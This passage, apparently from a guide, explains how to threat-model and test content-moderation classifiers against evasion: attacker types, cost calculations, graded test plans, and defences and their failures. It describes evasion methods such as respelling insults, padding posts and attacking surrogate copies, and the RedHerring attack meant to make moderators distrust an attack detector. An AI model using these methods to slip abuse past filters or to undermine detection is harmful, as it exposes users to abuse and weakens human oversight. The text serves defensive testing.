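Vidgen and colleagues needed 20 trained people and four months to test successive versions of one classifier. No platform can run such a test for every possible attacker, so testers have to choose which attackers to consider first. Many researchers start with the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited time and queries. People who run security systems tend to start with the attackers they already see, who mostly use simple tricks.

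### The case for the worst case

A defence that depends on a secret stops working when the secret gets out. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe how this happened to Cylance, an antivirus product based on machine learning. Home users could buy it, so anyone could take a copy apart. Outsiders worked out which strings of text the product treated as signs of harmless software, and malicious files containing those strings then passed as safe. Padding an abusive post with friendly words works the same way. In another case they describe, a badly configured web service publicly exposed a facial-recognition company's code and training data.

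Defences tested only against weak attacks also have a poor record. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al.) counts 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. These defences stopped standard attacks from finding the classifier's errors but did not remove them.

Expert attacks also spread to non-experts. If a specialist spends 200 hours building a rewording tool and 5,000 people use it once each, that is less than two and a half minutes of expert work per user. Attack libraries already distribute research methods this way. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues in a dissenting passage that the number of errors a classifier makes matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and reuse them against other classifiers. By that standard, one reliable attack that anyone can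 copy is worse than many scattered errors.

Limits on access can also change. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found no link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how much access their systems gave outsiders. Companies presumably set many of these limits for reasons other than security, such as cost, and could remove them for such reasons too. Grosse and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a setting that someone can change.

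### The case for the likely attacker

A platform can defend against the worst-case attacker by training a robust model, one designed to resist adversarial examples, but according to Raff and colleagues this can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Robust models also usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. This helps attackers who change nothing and hope for a mistake, a strategy Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". A platform that makes its classifier robust may therefore let more undisguised abuse through.

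Most attackers also have easier options than the attacks researchers study. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a much-cited threat in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

Eykholt and colleagues make a similar objection to a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 in that time. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector.

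Few organisations give outsiders the access that the worst case assumes. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs in 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but not inspect the model. The table compares the number of queries that respondents' systems allowed with the number that eleven published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
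|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few systems set their query limit at the number that most of the eleven attacks need. Those attacks would fail against systems with stricter limits, but systems with no limit would be open to all eleven.

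The survey covers many industries, including healthcare and car manufacturing, so its percentages do not describe moderation systems. A social platform, for instance, has to let users submit text, so the 36.5% figure for no query access does not apply to it. Respondents also reported only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater.

Reports of real attacks are scarce too. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a victim who never notices an evasion can't report it.

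### How each side answers the other

Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter exchange from July 2022 between Battista Biggio, who co-wrote *Wild Patterns*, and Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past detection. Biggio answered that defences exist to make attacks harder, and that people need to know when a model has not learned what they expect. Berlin replied that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, which would force the attacker to rebuild the tool.

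Apruzzese and colleagues think both were right but had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of someone who attacks at scale, while many research papers describe someone subtle. A subtle spammer, who carefully imitates an ordinary user, is hard to catch, but each post earns so little that the effort is rarely worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore consider it acceptable for Facebook's behaviour checks to miss the few who try.

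This reasoning applies to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to threaten a particular person needs only one message to arrive, and may spend an evening on it without expecting to earn anything. Careful spammers are rare, but that doesn't mean a platform can dismiss careful attackers in general.

The two sides disagree less about secrecy than they seem to. A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper considered it reasonable for a test to assume that attackers can only send queries, but unreasonable for it to rely on attackers not knowing about the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, but object to rejecting a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge. In a test of a moderation system, for example, the tester can assume that the attacker knows the platform corrects spelling and still limit the attacker to five attempts from one account.

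Researchers still disagree about how much a partial success matters. Raff and colleagues describe outsiders who copied Proofpoint's spam filter, using metadata the company had added to emails, and then used the copy to get past the original. They conclude that the filter needed no special repair because other parts of the detection system still worked. A defender of worst-case testing could answer that Proofpoint had unintentionally given outsiders what they needed to build a copy, and that the next attacker might attack the other parts too. Raff and colleagues also expect that as a company improves its ordinary security, attacks on its models will eventually become the easiest ones left. They recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans even if they don't need it now.

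Starting with simple attacks wastes little effort. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defence against an expert must also stop a novice who can make the same changes, so a classifier that fails against swapped letters has failed the harder test too. Passing the simple test doesn't show how the classifier would do against an expert, so the tester still has to decide whether to test expert attacks as well.

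### Cost-driven threat modelling

Apruzzese and colleagues propose making that decision by comparing costs for both attacker and defender, which they call cost-driven threat modelling. It has three steps:

1. **Estimate the likelihood.** Compare the attacker's benefit with the cost of the attack. A cheap attack with a large benefit is very likely, and an expensive one with a small benefit is unlikely.
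2. **Estimate the risk.** Combine the likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do.
3. **Decide on the defence.** Compare the risk with the cost of the defence. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth having, and an expensive defence against a low risk is not. The cases in between require judgement.

Suppose a spam operation earns one cent for every advertisement that stays up. It can buy a $300 tool that gets an extra 20 of every 100 advertisements past the classifier. If it posts 100,000 advertisements, the tool earns an extra $200 and isn't worth buying. If it posts a million, the tool earns an extra $2,000. The attack is therefore unlikely from the small operation and likely from the large one. If someone leaks the tool and it becomes free, both will use it.

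The attacker's costs should include labour, which Apruzzese and colleagues found researchers often overlook. A tester should estimate damage separately from the attacker's benefit, because the two can be very different. The spammer may earn one cent from an advertisement that cheats a reader out of $200. The platform may lose neither sum, so the tester has to state whether the damage includes harm to users.

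For the third step, Raff and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a robust model is worth having. Ignoring the extra cost of training, and assuming that every error costs the same, the two models break even when

*z* = *p* × *A*

Here *z* is the accuracy the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, *p* is the share of all inputs that are attacks and *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The formula favours the robust model because it assumes every attack fools the ordinary one.

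On a platform where 1% of posts are toxic and 8% of those are disguised, only 0.08% of all posts are attacks. With the same 95% accuracy, the platform could afford to lose just 0.076 points, or fewer than eight extra errors per 10,000 posts. But a successful attack may do much more damage than an ordinary error. If it costs *k* times as much, Raff and colleagues' starting equation gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

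The acceptable loss rises to about 0.75 points when *k* is 10 and 7 points when *k* is 100. The estimate of the damage can therefore change the decision, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

A platform can defend itself in other ways if it doesn't use a robust model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register before they can use a system, and retraining the model regularly so that known tricks stop working. They also recommend that staff check a random sample of the model's decisions, which would give the platform an estimate of *p*.

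### An illustrative calculation

This example combines figures from different studies to show the method and doesn't describe a real platform. Suppose users submit 100,000 toxic posts, of which 8% are disguised, the same share as in Wang and colleagues' sample. The classifier has a recall of 0.914 on plain posts and 0.597 on disguised ones, as BERT did in Kurita and colleagues' test.

| | Posts | Recall | Missed |
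|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92,000 | 0.914 | 7,912 |
| Disguised | 8,000 | 0.597 | 3,224 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 11,136 |

Disguised posts are only 8% of the toxic posts but 29% of the misses. Plain posts still make up most of the misses, so a platform that worked only on disguises would neglect the larger problem. The 29% also slightly overstates what a defence could achieve, because the classifier would still miss 688 of the disguised posts if it caught them as often as plain ones. Removing the whole effect of disguise would therefore prevent 2,536 misses, or 23% of the total.

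The next table shows how the disguised posts' share of the misses changes with their number and with the classifier's recall on them. Recall on plain posts stays at 0.914. A recall of 0.80 on disguised posts might represent clumsy disguises, and a recall of 0.05 an expert attack.

| Toxic posts that are disguised | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.597 | Recall 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 18% |
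| 8% | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| 20% | 37% | 54% | 73% |
| 40% | 61% | 76% | 88% |

At a recall of 0.597, disguised posts become the larger problem once they exceed about 18% of toxic posts. That threshold would fall to about 8% if experts, or people with their tools, wrote every disguised post.

A more realistic calculation separates the two groups. If experts write 100 of the 8,000 disguised posts and the classifier catches only 5% of those, it misses 95 expert posts and 3,184 simple ones. A perfect defence against the experts would prevent less than 1% of all misses. It would take about 2,400 expert posts, or 30% of the disguised posts, to cause as many misses as the simple disguises. A few experts working by hand would not write that many, but 2,400 people with a shared tool could by writing one post each. The platform should therefore watch for signs that a tool is spreading, such as the same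 unusual rewording from many unconnected accounts.

A defence can also make the total worse. Suppose a retrained classifier catches 20 points more of the disguised posts but 2 points fewer of the plain ones. It gains 1,600 disguised posts and loses 1,840 plain ones, so it misses 240 more posts overall. In general, such a defence pays only if the disguised share is greater than

loss on plain posts / (loss on plain posts + gain on disguised posts)

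Here that is 2/22, or 9.1%, just above the assumed 8%. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar comparison for image classifiers. One defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

This result is close enough that errors in the inputs could reverse it. Recall on ordinary users' disguises might be above 0.597, and the 8% might be too high or too low for a particular platform. A tester should replace both with figures from the platform's own posts and repeat the calculation with higher and lower values.

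### How the stakes change the answer

The calculation so far treats every missed post as equally harmful. In the three invented cases below, the harm and the attacker's motives vary.

A hobby forum might receive 1,000 toxic posts a year. At the rates in the example, its classifier would miss 111 of them, 32 of which would be disguised. If a volunteer needs two minutes to remove each post, the disguised ones would take about an hour a year. A button for reporting posts and a short list of respelled insults would be a sensible defence. Testing with expert attackers would cost far more than the harm it could prevent, and nobody has much reason to build a special tool for attacking this forum.

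A large platform that faces paid spam has to take skilled attackers more seriously, because the money makes them likely. The operation with a million advertisements can afford the $300 tool, so the platform's test should include an attacker who has one. The best defence may still lie outside the text classifier. If an account costs the spammers $1 and the platform closes it after 50 advertisements, each advertisement costs two cents and earns at most one, so the operation loses money however well it disguises the text. The test should combine a skilled attacker with realistic limits on accounts, since unlimited free queries would hide the effect of closing them.

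The likelihood of an attack matters less when a single miss could do grave harm. Suppose a children's game uses a classifier to block messages from adults who try to arrange a meeting with a child. Such adults may be rare, but they can be patient, and one success would do so much harm that even an unlikely attack is a high risk. Testers should therefore evaluate this filter against the strongest attacker they can simulate.

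The filter also needs protection against attackers with no skill. If it had a recall of 0.914 and each message were an independent attempt, someone who sent ten plainly worded messages would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. With a recall of 0.597, three disguised messages would give a 79% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, but handling disguises better wouldn't by itself make this filter safe. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019) makes the general point that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes.

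The game's operator could lower the threshold and have people review the extra flagged messages, accepting many false alarms. It could also suspend an account after the first confirmed attempt, or prevent adults from sending free text to children they don't know. The last measure would protect children even from a message that no classifier could recognise, but an adult could get around it by registering as a child. The worst-case test should also include that attacker.

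## Running the test and judging a defence

A platform usually faces several kinds of attacker, and a defence that stops one may do little against another. A useful test therefore tries the same classifier against a range of attackers, from weakest to strongest, and reports a result for each.

### Five attackers and one set of memes

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, used such a set to test classifiers that decide whether a meme (an image with a caption) is hateful. They ranked attackers by access and expertise:

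1. An attacker with full access has the classifier's design and parameters.
2. An attacker with dataset access has the training data and can train a similar classifier.
3. An attacker with feature-extractor access has only the public program that some of the classifiers use to find objects in images.
4. A technically skilled attacker with no access can practise on public image classifiers.
5. An attacker with no access and no expertise makes random changes.

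Their success rates cover only memes that the classifier had judged correctly before the attack. The six classifiers judged only 59% to 63% of the unaltered memes correctly, so each rate leaves out more than a third of the memes.

| Attacker | Success by altering the image | Success by altering the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 98% or 24%, depending on the type of classifier | 25–30% |
| Dataset access | 44% | 16–19% |
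| Feature-extractor access | 45% | Not applicable |
| Skilled, no access | 12–17% | Not tested |
| No access, no expertise | 5–8% | 9–15% |

In the text column, the attackers in the second and last rows could make the same maximum number of edits, so the difference in their results comes from practising on a similar classifier. When Evtimov and colleagues removed the limit on random edits, the success rate rose to about that of the attacker with full access, but people could no longer read the message. Without a limit or a validity check, random edits would therefore have seemed about as dangerous as an attack by someone with a copy of the classifier.

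The 24% is also misleading. It applies to the classifiers that use the public object finder, and an attacker who had only that object finder reached 45% (on a somewhat different set of memes). An attacker with full access has the object finder too and could have used the same method, so Evtimov and colleagues treat the 24% as a lower bound. In a graded test, the tester should let each stronger attacker use every method that the weaker ones used, and report the result of whichever works best.

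### A test plan for the football forum

The football forum from the first section could test its classifier against four attackers. All the figures in this plan are invented. The forum corrects a post's spelling before classifying it and removes anything that scores 0.50 or more. The tester collects 300 posts that contain insults and submits them unaltered. The forum catches 270, and every attacker starts from those.

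| | Unskilled user | Persistent user | Skilled outsider with a surrogate | Insider with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether the post stays up | Whether each version stays up, plus any warnings | Scores from the surrogate, and the forum's decision on the final version | Scores and internals of an exact copy of the system |
| Tools | A phone keyboard | A keyboard, one named version of a chatbot and notes on earlier removals | An attack library, public comments and a language model | All of these, plus the code of any defence |
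| Query limit | 3 versions of each post from one account | 20 versions of each post over a week from one account, with the usual penalties | No limit on the surrogate, 1 submission of each post to the forum | No limit on the copy |
| Validity check | Three readers see each successful post alone, and two must identify the insult | The same | A program screens versions during the search, then three readers check every success | The same as for the outsider |
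| Measure reported | Share of people who get at least one valid post through, and share of posts | The same, plus attempts and minutes before the first success, and accounts suspended | Share of the 270 posts that pass and stay valid, plus hours of preparation | Highest valid success rate of any attack, including the other three attackers' |

People should play the first two attackers, because a program would not get tired or give up. The outsider knows that the forum corrects spelling, since anyone could discover this by posting a few typos. The insider attacks a copy, so that test covers the classifier and its preprocessing but not the account checks.

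Suppose the skilled outsider gets 108 of the 270 posts past the forum, and readers still find the insult in 81 of those. The valid success rate is 81 out of 270, or 30%, whereas counting all 108 would give 40%. The forum also missed 30 posts before anyone altered them, so it now misses 111 of the 300, and its recall has fallen from 90% to 63%. With 270 posts, chance could easily move a rate of 30% by five points in either direction, so a defence that appeared to lower it to 28% might have had no effect.

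The tester also needs four groups of 300 harmless posts: ordinary posts, posts with everyday misspellings, posts in regional dialect and posts that use coded or drawn-out words. Suppose a defence cuts the outsider's success rate from 30% to 15% but raises false alarms on dialect posts from 2% to 8%. If the forum receives 20 skilfully disguised insults and 1,000 harmless dialect posts a week, the defence catches three more insults and wrongly removes 60 more harmless posts.

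Finally, the tester should choose all the attack settings on other posts and leave them alone once the test begins.

### How the choice of attacker changes a defence's score

A platform can undo some disguises before the text reaches the classifier. Le and colleagues tried this with one program that removes accents, one that replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters and one that corrects spelling. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over two classifiers and three collections of abusive text.

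| Attack | No defence | Accents and look-alikes | With spelling correction too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 51.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| VIPER | 53.5% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| TextBugger | 80.7% | 81.0% | 66.3% |
| ANTHRO (spellings collected from real comments) | 80.0% | 81.2% | 73.7% |

A tester who used only the first two attacks would conclude that the problem was nearly solved, because those attacks rely on accents and look-alike characters, which a program can reverse by rule. A spelling corrector checks for common errors and for words within a few letters, but people's deliberate misspellings vary much more. ANTHRO also tries many spellings of each word and needs only one that the corrector misses. The 73.7% figure is still for an attacker who sees the classifier's scores.

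Le and colleagues also trained a classifier on codes for how words sound, so that respelling a word by ear would not matter. Another defence, adversarial training, adds attacked texts with the correct labels to the training data. Each pair of success rates in the table gives the rate for toxic comments first, then the rate for cyberbullying.

| Defence | ANTHRO alone | ANTHRO combined with TextBugger |
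|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 72%, 71% | 82%, 88% |
| All three programs | 65%, 60% | 85%, 84% |
| Adversarial training on human spellings | 41%, 35% | 72%, 67% |
| Sound-based classifier | 14%, 15% | 86%, 92% |

The sound-based classifier is the best defence in one column and the worst in the other. TextBugger's typing errors often change how a word sounds, so an attacker who can use both kinds of spelling evades the defence almost completely.

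Defences also differ in what the developer must know about the attack. According to Kurita and colleagues, adversarial training requires the developer to know the details of the attack, including which words the attacker will disguise, and attackers can easily change those words. They propose a denoising model instead, which learns to recover the original word from its disguised form and the surrounding words. Its developer must know what kinds of character changes to expect but not which words the attacker will choose. The table gives recall on Wikipedia comments.

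| Classifier | Unaltered comments | Attacked comments | Attacked comments after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Denoising model | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.733 |
| Average of both models' scores | Not reported | 0.725 | 0.799 |

(For BERT on attacked comments, the paper also gives 0.597, the figure used in earlier sections.)

The denoising model was no better than BERT against the complete attack. When the attacker only disguised words, the denoising model's recall was 0.642 and BERT's was 0.608. When the attacker only padded the comments with harmless words, BERT did better, with a recall of 0.882 compared with 0.810. Each model partly made up for the other's weakness, which is probably why combining them helped so much.

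The last column shows adversarial training under favourable conditions, because the classifiers trained on the same kind of attack they later faced. Even so, recall stayed below its level on unaltered comments. On tweets, adversarial training raised recall under attack only from 0.342 to 0.446 for BERT and from 0.388 to 0.596 for the denoising model.

### When knowing the defence seems to hurt the attacker

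Sample Shielding, the defence that classifies random samples of a text and takes a vote, appeared to work better against attackers who knew about it. Rusert and Srinivasan tested it with four attacks, three classifiers and three text collections. When the defence sampled individual words, attackers succeeded on 13% to 36% of texts if they did not know about it and 0% to 15% if they did.

An attacker can always ignore what they know, so extra knowledge should not make their best attack worse. The explanation is that the attackers developed their texts on their own copies of the defended classifier, and the website then drew new random samples. Many texts that had narrowly fooled one set of samples did not fool the next. Attackers succeeded on 27% to 87% of texts against their own copies. On long film reviews, TextFooler fooled the attacker's defended copy of BERT 78% of the time, but only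 6% of these attacks worked on the website.

The attack stopped as soon as one set of samples gave the wrong answer. Even without adapting to the randomness, the informed attacker could have used the uninformed attacker's method, which succeeded 19% of the time on the same kind of reviews. The two tests used different numbers of texts and samples, but 19% is a better estimate of this attacker's minimum success rate than 6%.

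The results may also not apply to short comments. Each sample contains 30% of the words, which is about two of the seven in "The referee is a foolish old turnip". Of the 21 possible pairs, 10 contain neither "foolish" nor "turnip", so nearly half the votes would come from samples with no insult. Rusert and Srinivasan acknowledge that they did not test very short texts and that the defence might do worse on them.

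### A robust detector from December 2025

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) judges a defence by its worst result across several attacks as well as by its average. The worst result matters because attackers can choose whichever method works best.

The detector has a language model reword each post several times, then classifies the original and all the rewordings and averages the scores. A disguise that fools the classifier in the original wording is unlikely to survive in every rewording. The table shows attack success rates on a collection of tweets that contains rumours.

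| Detector | Character changes | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| BERT with rewording | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Five classifiers with rewording | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

The complete version of the detector also learns how much weight to give each classifier and each rewording. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Chai and colleagues trained it on the first three types of attack and tested it on the fourth. The fourth succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the first three. This is good evidence that the defence does more than memorise the attacks it was trained on.

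This experiment is weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, one who knows of the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Chai and colleagues say their attacker knows the details of the detector. But from their description, they appear to have generated one set of attacked texts for each condition and run all the detectors on it, in which case nobody adapted the attack to the rewording step. An attacker who knew about that step could look for insults that the language model tends to soften, because the rewordings would then score lower than the original.

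The defence also takes a lot of computation, because every post needs several rewordings and five classifiers must process each one. A large platform could use it only for posts near the threshold, but Chai and colleagues' figures would not apply to that arrangement.

### An attack on the moderators' trust

The usual test counts an attack as successful when banned text gets past the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attacker who instead wants to make people distrust the attack detector. In its threat model, a website's classifier rejects banned posts, then a detector checks the posts that passed and sends any that look deliberately altered to a human moderator. The attacker adds words that make the detector report an attack but leave the classifier's decision correct. Moderators who see this often enough may stop trusting the detector, and the company may switch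 it off.

Rusert tested three detectors on news items and film reviews. Their average accuracy on the altered texts fell by 39, 62 and 39 points. The detector that compares word frequencies, which Chen and colleagues also tried, lost the most accuracy. On long film reviews, it fell from 87–92% to 9–23%. The classifiers' own accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average, so a test that recorded only classifier errors would have shown an improvement.

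Three annotators then saw texts with both programs' outputs and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts from an ordinary synonym attack, but on only 41% of RedHerring texts. These figures measure agreement on individual texts, so they don't show how long moderators would take to lose trust in the detector or whether they would begin to ignore its correct warnings.

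An ordinary user could not carry out the attack as tested, because the attacker in the test sees scores from both programs. The attacker would also need harmless posts, since the classifier would reject banned ones before the detector examined them. But the attack could do damage before anyone loses trust in the detector. If someone submits 500 such posts and the detector flags 60% of them, moderators have 300 extra posts to check, which takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. A test for this goal should record false flags, moderators' time and whether moderators still act on correct warnings afterwards.

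Rusert proposes overruling the detector when the classifier is very confident, because evasion attacks usually leave the classifier less sure. On news items, this raised the word-frequency detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. But the detector then caught only 88.9% of ordinary synonym attacks, down from 96.8%, so the right setting depends on which attacker the platform expects. Retraining a different detector on RedHerring texts helped much less, raising its accuracy on new ones from 3–11% to 12–16%.

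### Faults that make a defence look better than it is

**Testing only known perturbations.** Wang and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier on 300 disguised abusive posts that had fooled it. Before retraining, their disguises caused errors on 12.0% to 81.4% of posts, depending on the method. Afterwards the range was 0% to 5.9%, and accuracy on unaltered posts fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the same program produced the disguises for both retraining and the new test, using the same methods, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a method it hadn't been trained on. A near-perfect score is a sign of this fault when the attacks in the test match those in training. Leaving one method out of training and testing on it fixes the problem.

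A test has **no adaptive attacker** if the tester created the attacked texts before adding the defence, or with a copy of the classifier that lacked it, because the attacker could not respond to the defence. A result like Sample Shielding's, where better-informed attackers do worse, also suggests that the tester has not found those attackers' best attack.

When a test has **no validity check**, the success rate keeps rising as the tester allows more edits, and random changes work about as well as carefully chosen ones. Both happened with the memes. A defence can also look worse than it is, because it gets no credit for correctly accepting a text that has lost its abusive meaning.

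A test that covers only toxic comments misses the false alarms a defence may raise on dialect or ordinary misspelling. Kurita and colleagues concentrate on toxic comments because people who post harmless ones have no reason to fool the classifier. But those people still misspell words, and adversarial training can make the classifier flag more harmless comments. After this training, BERT's recall on unaltered comments was almost the same, but its F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653. These figures imply that precision fell from about 0.55 to 0.51, so roughly 49 of every 100 flagged comments were harmless, up from 45.

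Retraining on disguised abuse alone can make this worse, and all 300 examples that Wang and colleagues added were toxic. The problem would barely lower accuracy on a standard collection if few of its harmless posts contained dialect or misspellings. A report could also miss it by giving recall or attack success on banned posts but no separate false-alarm rates for these groups.

**Miscalibrated scores.** A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a badly calibrated classifier can seem robust because its scores no longer guide the attacker. A classifier first computes a raw value for each category and then converts these values into probabilities:

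*P*(*c*) = exp(*l*ₒ/*T*) / Σ exp(*l*ᵢ/*T*)

Here *l*ₒ is the raw value for category *c*, the sum covers all categories, and *T* is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the raw value for "insult" is 2 higher than for "no insult", and deleting a word reduces the gap to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the insult score falls from 0.88 to 0.82, and the attacker learns that the word matters. At a temperature of 0.1, both scores round to 1.0000, so the attacker can't tell whether the word matters. The classifier's decision is the same at either temperature.

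The table shows accuracy on short film reviews. For the last column, Raina and colleagues adjusted the temperature so that the scores were informative again, ran the attack and then gave the resulting texts to the original classifier.

| Classifier | Unaltered reviews | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | Not needed |
| The same one with extreme scores | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
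| One form of adversarial training | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The classifier in the second row makes the same decisions as the one in the first, so its apparent robustness came entirely from hiding information. Nearly all the benefit of the adversarial training in the third row disappeared in the same way, although nobody had made those scores extreme on purpose. Raina and colleagues found a smaller gain that survived recalibration. Training at a high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one point.

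Poor calibration shows up as scores that cluster near 0 and 1, or that almost all lie near 0.5. Another way to check is to run an attack that uses only the predicted labels, because changing the temperature doesn't change them. If a defence stops attacks that use scores but not attacks that use only labels, its apparent robustness may come from poor calibration.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

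1. What did the attacker want, know and have, and how many attempts could they make from how many accounts?
2. Did the test cover the whole moderation system or only the classifier?
3. Did the success rate exclude texts that the classifier misjudged before the attack, and how many were there?
4. How many altered texts did people read, what question did they answer, and how many texts kept the meaning the attacker needed?
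5. Did someone who knew about the defence attack the finished version, with every method available to weaker attackers?
6. Which attacks did the developers leave out of training, and what was the result on those alone?
7. What was the worst result, as well as the average?
8. How did false alarms change on ordinary posts, misspelled posts, dialect and harmless coded language, each counted separately?
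9. Did the result hold after recalibration or against an attack that used only decisions?
10. Were the texts similar in language, length and subject to those on the platform where the defence will run?
11. Which version of the system did the researchers test, and when?
12. How much computing, delay and moderators' time does the defence add, and could an attacker deliberately increase them?
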